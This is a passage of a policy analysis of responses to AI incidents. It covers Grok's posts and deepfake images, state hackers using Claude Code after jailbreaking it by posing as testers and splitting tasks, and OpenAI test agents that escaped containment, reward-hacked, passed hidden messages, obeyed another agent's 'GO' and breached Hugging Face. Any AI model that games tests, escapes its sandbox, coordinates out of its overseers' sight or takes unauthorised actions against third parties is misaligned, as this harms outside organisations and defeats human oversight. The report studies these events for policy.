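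| 11 July | 20 members of the US House | Sent Musk questions | No | xAI answered in August |
| 14 July | US Department of Defense | xAI announced its contract, worth up to $200 million | Yes, as a contract | Senators were still objecting to military use of Grok in 2026 |
| By August | US General Services Administration | Dropped Grok from a planned offer to agencies | No | The agency signed a deal with xAI on 25 September |

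The Turkish court was the only body that forced X to do anything about Grok that July, and it acted for reasons other than the praise of Hitler. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) says that the authorities objected to insults against President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* says that the order relied on a law that allows blocking to protect national security and public order. Turkey has used this law often, so the court needed no new policy on AI.

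The court also had limited success. A wider order against Grok never took effect. A second order, against Grok's X account, became public in September, but X did not enforce it at first. X seems to have been more willing to hide particular posts than to withdraw its chatbot from a country.

Poland responded just as quickly but had less power. Grok had insulted several Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, wrote to the Commission asking it to open a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms. He also warned that Poland could ban X, as PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reported. The Commission opened its formal case on Grok 201 days after his letter, when public debate had moved to a different problem.

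In Washington, most of the protest came in letters. Twenty House members wrote to Musk, and Don Bacon was the only Republican among them. A second letter, on 22 July, came from Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, with 14 colleagues from both chambers, as Axios reported in *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*. It set an 11 August deadline for answers about xAI's testing. When xAI replied to the House letter, Tom Suozzi, who had helped lead that letter, called the response thorough and encouraging and warned companies to be vigilant. American law protects most hateful speech, so regulators had little to enforce.

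### The government as a customer

The US government could stop buying Grok without a new law. In *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, Mathews (2025) reported that on 14 July xAI announced both the military contract and its place on the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule, a list of suppliers from which federal agencies can buy.

The contract was probably not a response to the posts. According to Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later wrote to the Department of Defense citing reports that it had not considered xAI for such work before March 2025 and had added the company late. Officials had therefore probably made most of the decision before July. They could still have delayed the announcement, but they evidently saw no need to and made it six days after the posts.

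Warren asked who would be responsible if Grok failed. Ten House Democrats had already asked on 18 July whether Musk could alter the military version himself, as Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* reported. That was a good question, because a few instructions had quickly changed the public version. In 2026 another group of Senate Democrats, led by Jon Ossoff, objected to the department's decision to use Grok in its networks, and by then they could also cite the image scandal.

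The GSA's behaviour was less consistent. Its leaders had been so keen on Grok that they overrode staff who had doubts, one of whom described the discussions to Wired, according to The Independent. The week after the posts, the leaders were still asking about progress. Then, just before the GSA was due to announce a partnership with xAI, staff were ordered to remove Grok from the offer. Futurism reported that two employees believed the posts were the reason, but the official reason is unclear.

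Any effect the posts had on federal policy was brief. On 25 September, 79 days after them, GSA announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. GSA (2025) called this its longest agreement of the kind for AI. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, read it as a sign that Musk and President Trump, who had quarrelled publicly that year, were getting on better. Their quarrel might also have contributed to Grok's removal, so the episode is weak evidence that the posts changed federal policy at all.

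The American reaction to Grok resembles the one in *AI 2027*, where the government expands OpenBrain's contract after a scandal, except that the fictional government gets an oversight committee in return.

### The images of early 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than 8,000 an hour. Euronews (2026) gives a figure of about 6,700 an hour for early January. Either rate was far too high for moderators to check the images by hand. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material.

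X again focused on users at first, saying that those who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) also mentions regulatory action in Malaysia and Indonesia.

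The British case rests on the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation of X and xAI on 3 February.

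The Commission followed on 26 January by opening a case under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

These investigations have been much slower than the first reactions. In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom had still made no finding about the images. The European case was also still open in early December 2026. That is not unusually slow. The Commission took two years to issue its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025 over matters unrelated to Grok.

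X's fix seems to have been incomplete. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting around the new restrictions were publicly available. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Clubic also reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its share sale.

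The EU agreed in May to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the agreement as a response to outrage over Grok.

Legislators responded to the images by adding the ban to a bill that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through the European Parliament, said he was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban. The resulting law also gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

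### Was the difference that the images were illegal?

The simplest explanation for the stronger response in 2026 is that regulators already had laws against such images. Britain supports this explanation in one respect. Ofcom wanted answers from both X and xAI about much the same kind of image, but the law let it investigate only X over those images. It could not pursue the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate website because the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person in private (Ofcom, 2026).

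But laws against some hate speech already existed in July 2025. The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content had applied since March, yet Digital Policy Alert's (2026) timeline of Ofcom's case begins in January 2026. In May 2026, Ofcom obtained promises from X about illegal hate and terrorist content. The law had not changed much by then, but Ofcom (2026) said it had become particularly concerned after attacks on British Jews, including one at a Manchester synagogue.

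The EU provides the closest comparison, because the Commission could use the same law against the same platform both times. It waited after receiving Poland's request in July, but opened a case within weeks of the image scandal. The existence of a law therefore cannot explain the difference.

How clearly the law applies may explain more of the difference in government responses. Antisemitic posts can be vile without being illegal, and a regulator may have to examine each one under national law. Vergnolle points out that child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal content. An official who acts against it also runs little risk of seeming to punish an opinion. In Turkey, insulting the president is clearly a crime, and the court acted on about 50 posts within a day.

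The two incidents also differed in severity. The July posts lasted for hours and mostly insulted groups or public figures, although one user had good reason to feel threatened. The images came in enormous numbers over many days and humiliated recognisable people. Comparing the two incidents therefore can't separate the effect of a clear prohibition from that of greater harm. Turkey's response is the best evidence that a government with a legal power and a strong wish to use it can act quickly even when the harm is slight.

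### Which predictions fit

The more harmful incident drew the stronger response, as people who expect serious incidents to force action would predict. Grok's posts led mainly to repairs and letters, while the more harmful images led to formal investigations and, within a year, a binding ban. The ban was also part of a bill that legislators were already considering, which is consistent with Kingdon's account of policy windows. Turkey fits the pattern of severity less well, because it issued the fastest binding order in response to some of the least harmful posts.

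The expectation that people would explain the incident away fits xAI and the Department of Defense better than Congress. Musk blamed Grok's compliance with users, Lim blamed a bug, and the military contract stayed in place. The lawmakers who wrote to Musk took the posts seriously and asked sensible technical questions, but lacked the votes or legal powers to do much more. The European ban is only partly a response in the wrong place. Like the chatbot laws, it does nothing to slow the development of more capable AI, but it addresses the harm that prompted it.

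The mild reaction of July 2025 fits the view that the response has matched the harm quite well, since xAI stopped the posts within a day. It is less clear whether the fix worked. The old instructions do not seem to have come back. Lim had also assured Congress that xAI had rigorous processes and comprehensive safeguards, yet Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, and the image scandal began within months of Lim's letter.

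The three views largely leave out governments' roles as buyers of AI and protectors of their own companies. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's challenge in an EU court to the €120 million fine. The Commission said it was ready to defend its position in court. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, but any penalty over Grok would come from the same regulator under the same law.

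## AI-run cyber-espionage: restraint or more AI for defence?

When people used Grok to undress others in photographs, regulators could blame its maker or its users. After a state-backed cyberattack, people can also blame a hostile government, and the obvious remedy is better defences. Sceptics of warning shots therefore expect this kind of misuse to speed up AI development. They are making two claims, that misuse won't slow AI development and that it will speed it up, and the first could be true without the second.

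On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in what the company believed was the first large cyberattack to run mostly without people.

### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company found the campaign in mid-September and attributed it "with high confidence" to the Chinese group. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

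Human operators chose the targets. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then looked for and tested weaknesses in the targets' networks, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators got around Claude's training by posing as a security firm testing defences and splitting the work into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

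Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. It presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure seems to cover running the attacks, not preparing for them. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had built it. He thought the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. By his account, AI saved a spy agency a lot of labour but did not choose its targets.

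Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It later improved its detection of such attacks. Anthropic argued that developing models capable of these attacks should continue because the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude to go through the evidence.

### Missing evidence

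Many security researchers were unimpressed. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that investigators usually publish them.

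Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described only off-the-shelf techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with ordinary hacking tools, and how often people had to intervene.

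Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories that had agreements to exchange such information. This may have helped those defenders, but everyone else had to rely on the company's public account, which contained an error. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests, often several per second, so the original wording made the attack look hundreds of times faster than it was.

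Some of the evidence against China was also not public. Klein cited overlaps with the equipment and habits of known Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Somebody else could imitate those hours, but Klein said he had further evidence he could not reveal. On 14 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, objected to accusations without evidence and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). China regularly rejects such accusations, so his response is weak evidence either way.

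Another puzzle is why Chinese spies would use an American product whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. Anthropic later told Congress that the spies needed Claude because American limits on chip exports had held Chinese models back. That explanation is simpler, but it also supports a policy Anthropic wanted.

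### Did the report serve Anthropic's policy aims?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Democratic senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said Anthropic was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. Meta had released open models itself, so it also had something at stake.

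Anthropic's requests to Congress a month later only partly fit this charge. It asked for a permanent legal basis for the government centre that tests its models under a voluntary agreement, better channels for sharing threat information, and more AI tools for defenders. It also supported light transparency rules for the largest developers, and none of its proposals would ban open models.

Its remaining request, to keep advanced chips away from China, would hold back Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic, some of which release open models. The espionage report therefore helped the company argue for its existing policies. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the campaign was invented, and few critics claimed it was.

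### What happened in Congress

Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that on 26 November, 13 days after the announcement, Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) credited Anthropic with a "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity, so the request treated him more as an expert than as a suspect.

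Before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said on television that if "the bad guys" were going to attack with AI, the United States should use AI in its defences. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) quotes this alongside a promise that the hearing would examine how AI could strengthen detection and defence.

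Amodei did not appear at the hearing on 17 December. Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows little support for restraint. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said early on, "This is not about slowing innovation." Morgan Luttrell, another Republican, did not think the country could stop, because "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going".

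Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, came closest to asking for limits on the models. He thought a request to find somebody's weaknesses should set off an alarm, and he asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI. Royal Hansen of Google answered by describing his company's security framework, and Magaziner's time ran out. Such an alarm would be hard to build because a hospital testing its own network makes much the same request as a spy posing as a hospital, and refusing both would leave the hospital worse off.

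Much of the anger was directed at China, and several members treated the campaign as a Chinese attack on the United States. Magaziner called it an attack "against our country", and the committee's press release described an attack "against the U.S. company". Graham had to explain that nobody had broken into Anthropic. The attackers had used an American product to help them attack organisations around the world, and his written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

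Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, then turned that anger on President Trump, who had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, shared their worry about chips. So while Congress was discussing the attack, the White House was loosening limits on chip sales, one of the most direct ways to respond to China.

At the end of the hearing, Ogles offered to set up a working group with the industry. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reported that members of both parties were still trying to figure out how regulating these threats would work. Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst had already written to the national cyber director on 2 December, urging his office to keep coordinating with Congress and other agencies (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive quotes their call for a "robust response".

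### The rules and money that followed

The House passed two relevant bills in November 2025, both introduced before Anthropic's report. One, introduced in September, would renew federal cybersecurity grants for states and local governments, including for systems that use AI. The other, introduced in April, would create a task force on hackers backed by the Chinese state.

President Trump signed the largest federal measure, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026, more than six months after the report. The order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community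 banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including the most advanced AI models where appropriate (Federal Register, 2026).

Trump's AI executive order lets developers choose whether to show the government their models before release. It explicitly disclaims any intention to create compulsory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access before release, while the final order asks for about a month. The White House had dropped a stricter version two weeks earlier after the industry complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

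AI's ability to find flaws in software had become a separate worry by then, so not all of this can be credited to the espionage campaign. On 13 May the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) published a letter asking the national cyber director to plan for a surge in AI-discovered flaws and to give trusted defenders wider access to the tools that find them. The campaign may have made officials more receptive, but the order fits this later concern at least as well.

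| Act | Binding? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans accounts and improves detection, from September 2025 | No | Strengthening defence |
| House passes cybersecurity grants, November 2025 | Not without the Senate and President | Strengthening defence |
| House passes a task force on Chinese state hackers, November 2025 | Not without the Senate and President | Aimed at China |
| Hassan and Ernst's letter, December 2025 | No | Strengthening defence |
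| House hearing, December 2025 | No | Strengthening defence, with demands aimed at China |
| Executive order, June 2026 | On federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Strengthening defence |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Limiting AI |
| Federal advisory on the copying of American models, September 2026 | No | Aimed at China |

The account bans restricted particular users, but Anthropic kept selling and improving the model. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American models. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this groundless. The dispute was about copying, so it is weak evidence of how Washington responds to hacking.

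The export controls are the exception in the table, and they seem to be the same episode as the three-week withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model. Oddly, the government restricted Anthropic over a reported weakness in a model's safeguards, but had not done so earlier, when spies actually used one of its models.

The restriction also drew complaints. In August 2026 a group of senators wrote that even justified interventions can do wider harm if the standards are opaque or unpredictable. They pointed out that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American sanctions had nearly doubled during the controls, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model during the July breach, according to CyberScoop. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026), which published the letter, presented it as a call for a clear public framework. The senators wanted predictable limits, although fear of losing to China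 shaped their argument here too.

### Would more AI help the defenders?

Hansen made the best case for the defensive response at the House hearing. Defenders have to stop every attack, but they far outnumber attackers, and AI could let them find and repair flaws at a scale people cannot manage. Google had built an agent that repairs software flaws automatically. Restricting American models would not keep such tools from every attacker, since some would build or steal them.

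Figures in Coates's written testimony make this less reassuring. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. The median repair took 32 days, while attackers can start exploiting a serious flaw on a large scale in a median of five days. If these figures are right, finding flaws is often easier than repairing them. An AI that finds a thousand more flaws does little for a small hospital with nobody to install the repairs, unless AI does that work too.

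None of this shows that the campaign sped up AI development. The executive order may bring developers more customers, and it gives them a respectable reason to keep improving their models' hacking skills. But American companies were already racing, and nobody has identified a model that appeared sooner because of the espionage. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that this misuse did not slow the companies down.

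### Mexico and Binance

Anthropic predicted that other attackers would soon use agents in the same way. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, intruders used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses and obtained large amounts of private data. The intruders changed their code faster than any person could have written the changes, which showed that they were using AI.

The case shows that outsiders can sometimes detect AI's part in an attack without help from the company that made the model. It is a poorer test of whether such attacks lead to restraint, because Mexico has little power over models made abroad and American politicians had less reason to treat the breach as an attack on their own country.

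In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of the company's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

How much AI contributed is disputed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, calling this an AI-run theft exaggerates the attackers' use of AI and draws attention away from the tool Binance had installed.

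The theft also complicates the case for answering AI attacks with more AI. A defensive agent needs access to the systems it protects, so a thief who takes control of it may gain that access too. The sensible response to the Binance incident would be to limit what such tools can reach, which would restrict how companies use AI, not how fast developers improve it.

### Moonshot's choice

One developer did reduce its model's hacking ability to limit misuse. Moonshot, the Chinese company that American agencies had accused of copying in September, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

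The previous model had scored 33%. Without the removal, the new one would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability but did not come close to stopping it.

Moonshot had a particular reason to act before it released the model for anyone to download on 4 November. A developer cannot ban a spy's account when the spy runs the model on his own computers. Someone with enough skill could still retrain the model on the missing material. The choice does not seem to have hurt Moonshot much. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the model led its downloadable rivals on a general index of AI progress.

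Moonshot voluntarily accepted a lower score while competing with other companies, which counts against the argument that competition makes restraint impossible. The decision is weaker evidence that incidents force restraint, because Moonshot's stated aim was to limit misuse in general and no particular attack is known to have prompted it.

### How this compares with *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, defending *AI 2027*, gave secrecy as one reason why only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's top problem in 2027. Anthropic published its findings on the espionage campaign within about two months. But it named none of the victims, and no petrol station or hospital visibly stopped working, so most people had little to notice. Disclosure alone may not be enough to test the forecast, and 2027 has not begun.

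The scenario was more accurate about who would respond and how they would see the problem. Its officials treat AI hacking as an issue of national security and rivalry with China, as most members at the December hearing did. The President in the story retaliates with cyberattacks, but any real retaliation for the 2025 campaign would probably be secret.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House tightens controls on chip exports. The real White House agreed to loosen them about a month after Anthropic accused China of cyber-espionage.

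## OpenAI's models break out of a test: the Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being asked to, whereas people had chosen the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign. This is the closest real event to the loss of control in forecasters' scenarios, though none of them described exactly this. The reaction to it is therefore the best test so far of their predictions about what companies and governments would do.

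### How long it took to notice

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it ran them in a confined environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, searched for the answers to the test, and by 11 July had entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

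Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but did not know whose. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents had got in. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI realized that its own models were behind the attack. It admitted responsibility the next day.

The delay looks worse when counted from the earlier warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. At the beginning of July, agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal services. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the messages, so their staff repaired the service and testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. The early complaint from India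 about Microsoft's Sydney also seems not to have reached the people who needed to see it.

### OpenAI's explanation

The agents were cheating, which OpenAI lists first among four causes. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The second cause was persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up on them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

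Many agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days even though this cheating could not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

The other two causes concern how the agents influenced each other. They had separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, but they found ways to share discoveries and began to adopt one another's goals. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking a real company was outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO", which the first treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

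This was misalignment that went beyond cheating. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group. The behaviour still began as an attempt to get a good test score, though, and OpenAI's account describes no plan to escape permanently.

The missing safeguards were more ordinary. OpenAI monitored much of its internal AI use, but not these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known precautions would have prevented the breach. The first finding is slightly too favorable, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after learning what it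 had missed.

### The August announcement

AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the start of OpenAI's first pause to July. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August but did not say when it had started.

The confusion probably arises because OpenAI took two measures. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Some of that work resumed fairly soon under tighter controls. The second measure was the two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI described this halt in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August. In an interview published on 28 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "paused training".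 That would fit a start in late July, although he may have meant the first measure.

OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was that its Astra model might rate "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems by itself, without instructions on how to do it. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it dates its decision to treat the model accordingly to 7 August. If the halt had begun by 4 August, that decision cannot have caused it, though earlier signs about Astra might have.

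Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on products for customers. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote that the work had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research, but it gave no figure for the delay. It estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites outside experts who thought the company had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. For a company of OpenAI's size, the delay almost certainly cost more than that.

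OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had shown how urgent they were. Eight days later, it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra. The later statement is more convincing, because the first halt came straight after the breach and the new monitoring rules cover the kind of test in which it happened.

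The slowdown delayed Astra but did not stop it. By 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra in a letter as OpenAI's "newest model".

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that would require a pause. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had promised to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards, but its models had also got out of test environments, and outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's report.

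### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the intrusion. The breach gave Lieu and Moran a striking example for a bill they had already written, which is the sequence Kingdon described.

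In the first of two stages, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security make rules requiring developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

The second stage is the emergency power. If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident had occurred, he could order the developer to act, up to and including a shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

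The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Four kinds of incident count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
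- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All four must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exception is sensible, because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour without reporting every instance. California's SB 53 makes a similar exception for staged deception. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

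A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. That might resolve the first problem, though the bill does not define "other structured testing". It would not resolve the second, because a research model with no customers does not earn $500 million. As written, the best-known bill to follow the breach would therefore probably not have applied to the model that did most of it. The Secretary could later change which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill gives him no similar power over the list of incidents.

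The power itself has also drawn objections. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill does name the official and the triggers, but the last trigger is very broad, since chatbots constantly pursue small goals that nobody intended. A shutdown could also interrupt hospitals or businesses that depend on the model, though the bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

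At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, but its prospects had improved somewhat. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and they will control the House from January. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before then.

### Letters, inquiries and other bills

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also had his proposal ready before the breach became public. He wanted developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. He said afterwards that the breach was exactly why the country needed such tests, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Like the Kill Switch Act, his plan does nothing about a model that its developer never plans to release.

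On 10 August, Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions (Office of Congressman Casar, 2026). They asked for the logs of the breach and a full timeline. They also asked whether anyone had warned the company, how often its agents had exceeded their limits in the past year, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's reply became public on 2 September. The company said its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It had also made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. The reply did not include the logs. Casar wrote back that it did not address self-improving AI or whether OpenAI would guarantee that this would not happen again, and he set a new deadline of 15 September.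 The Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not compel an answer.

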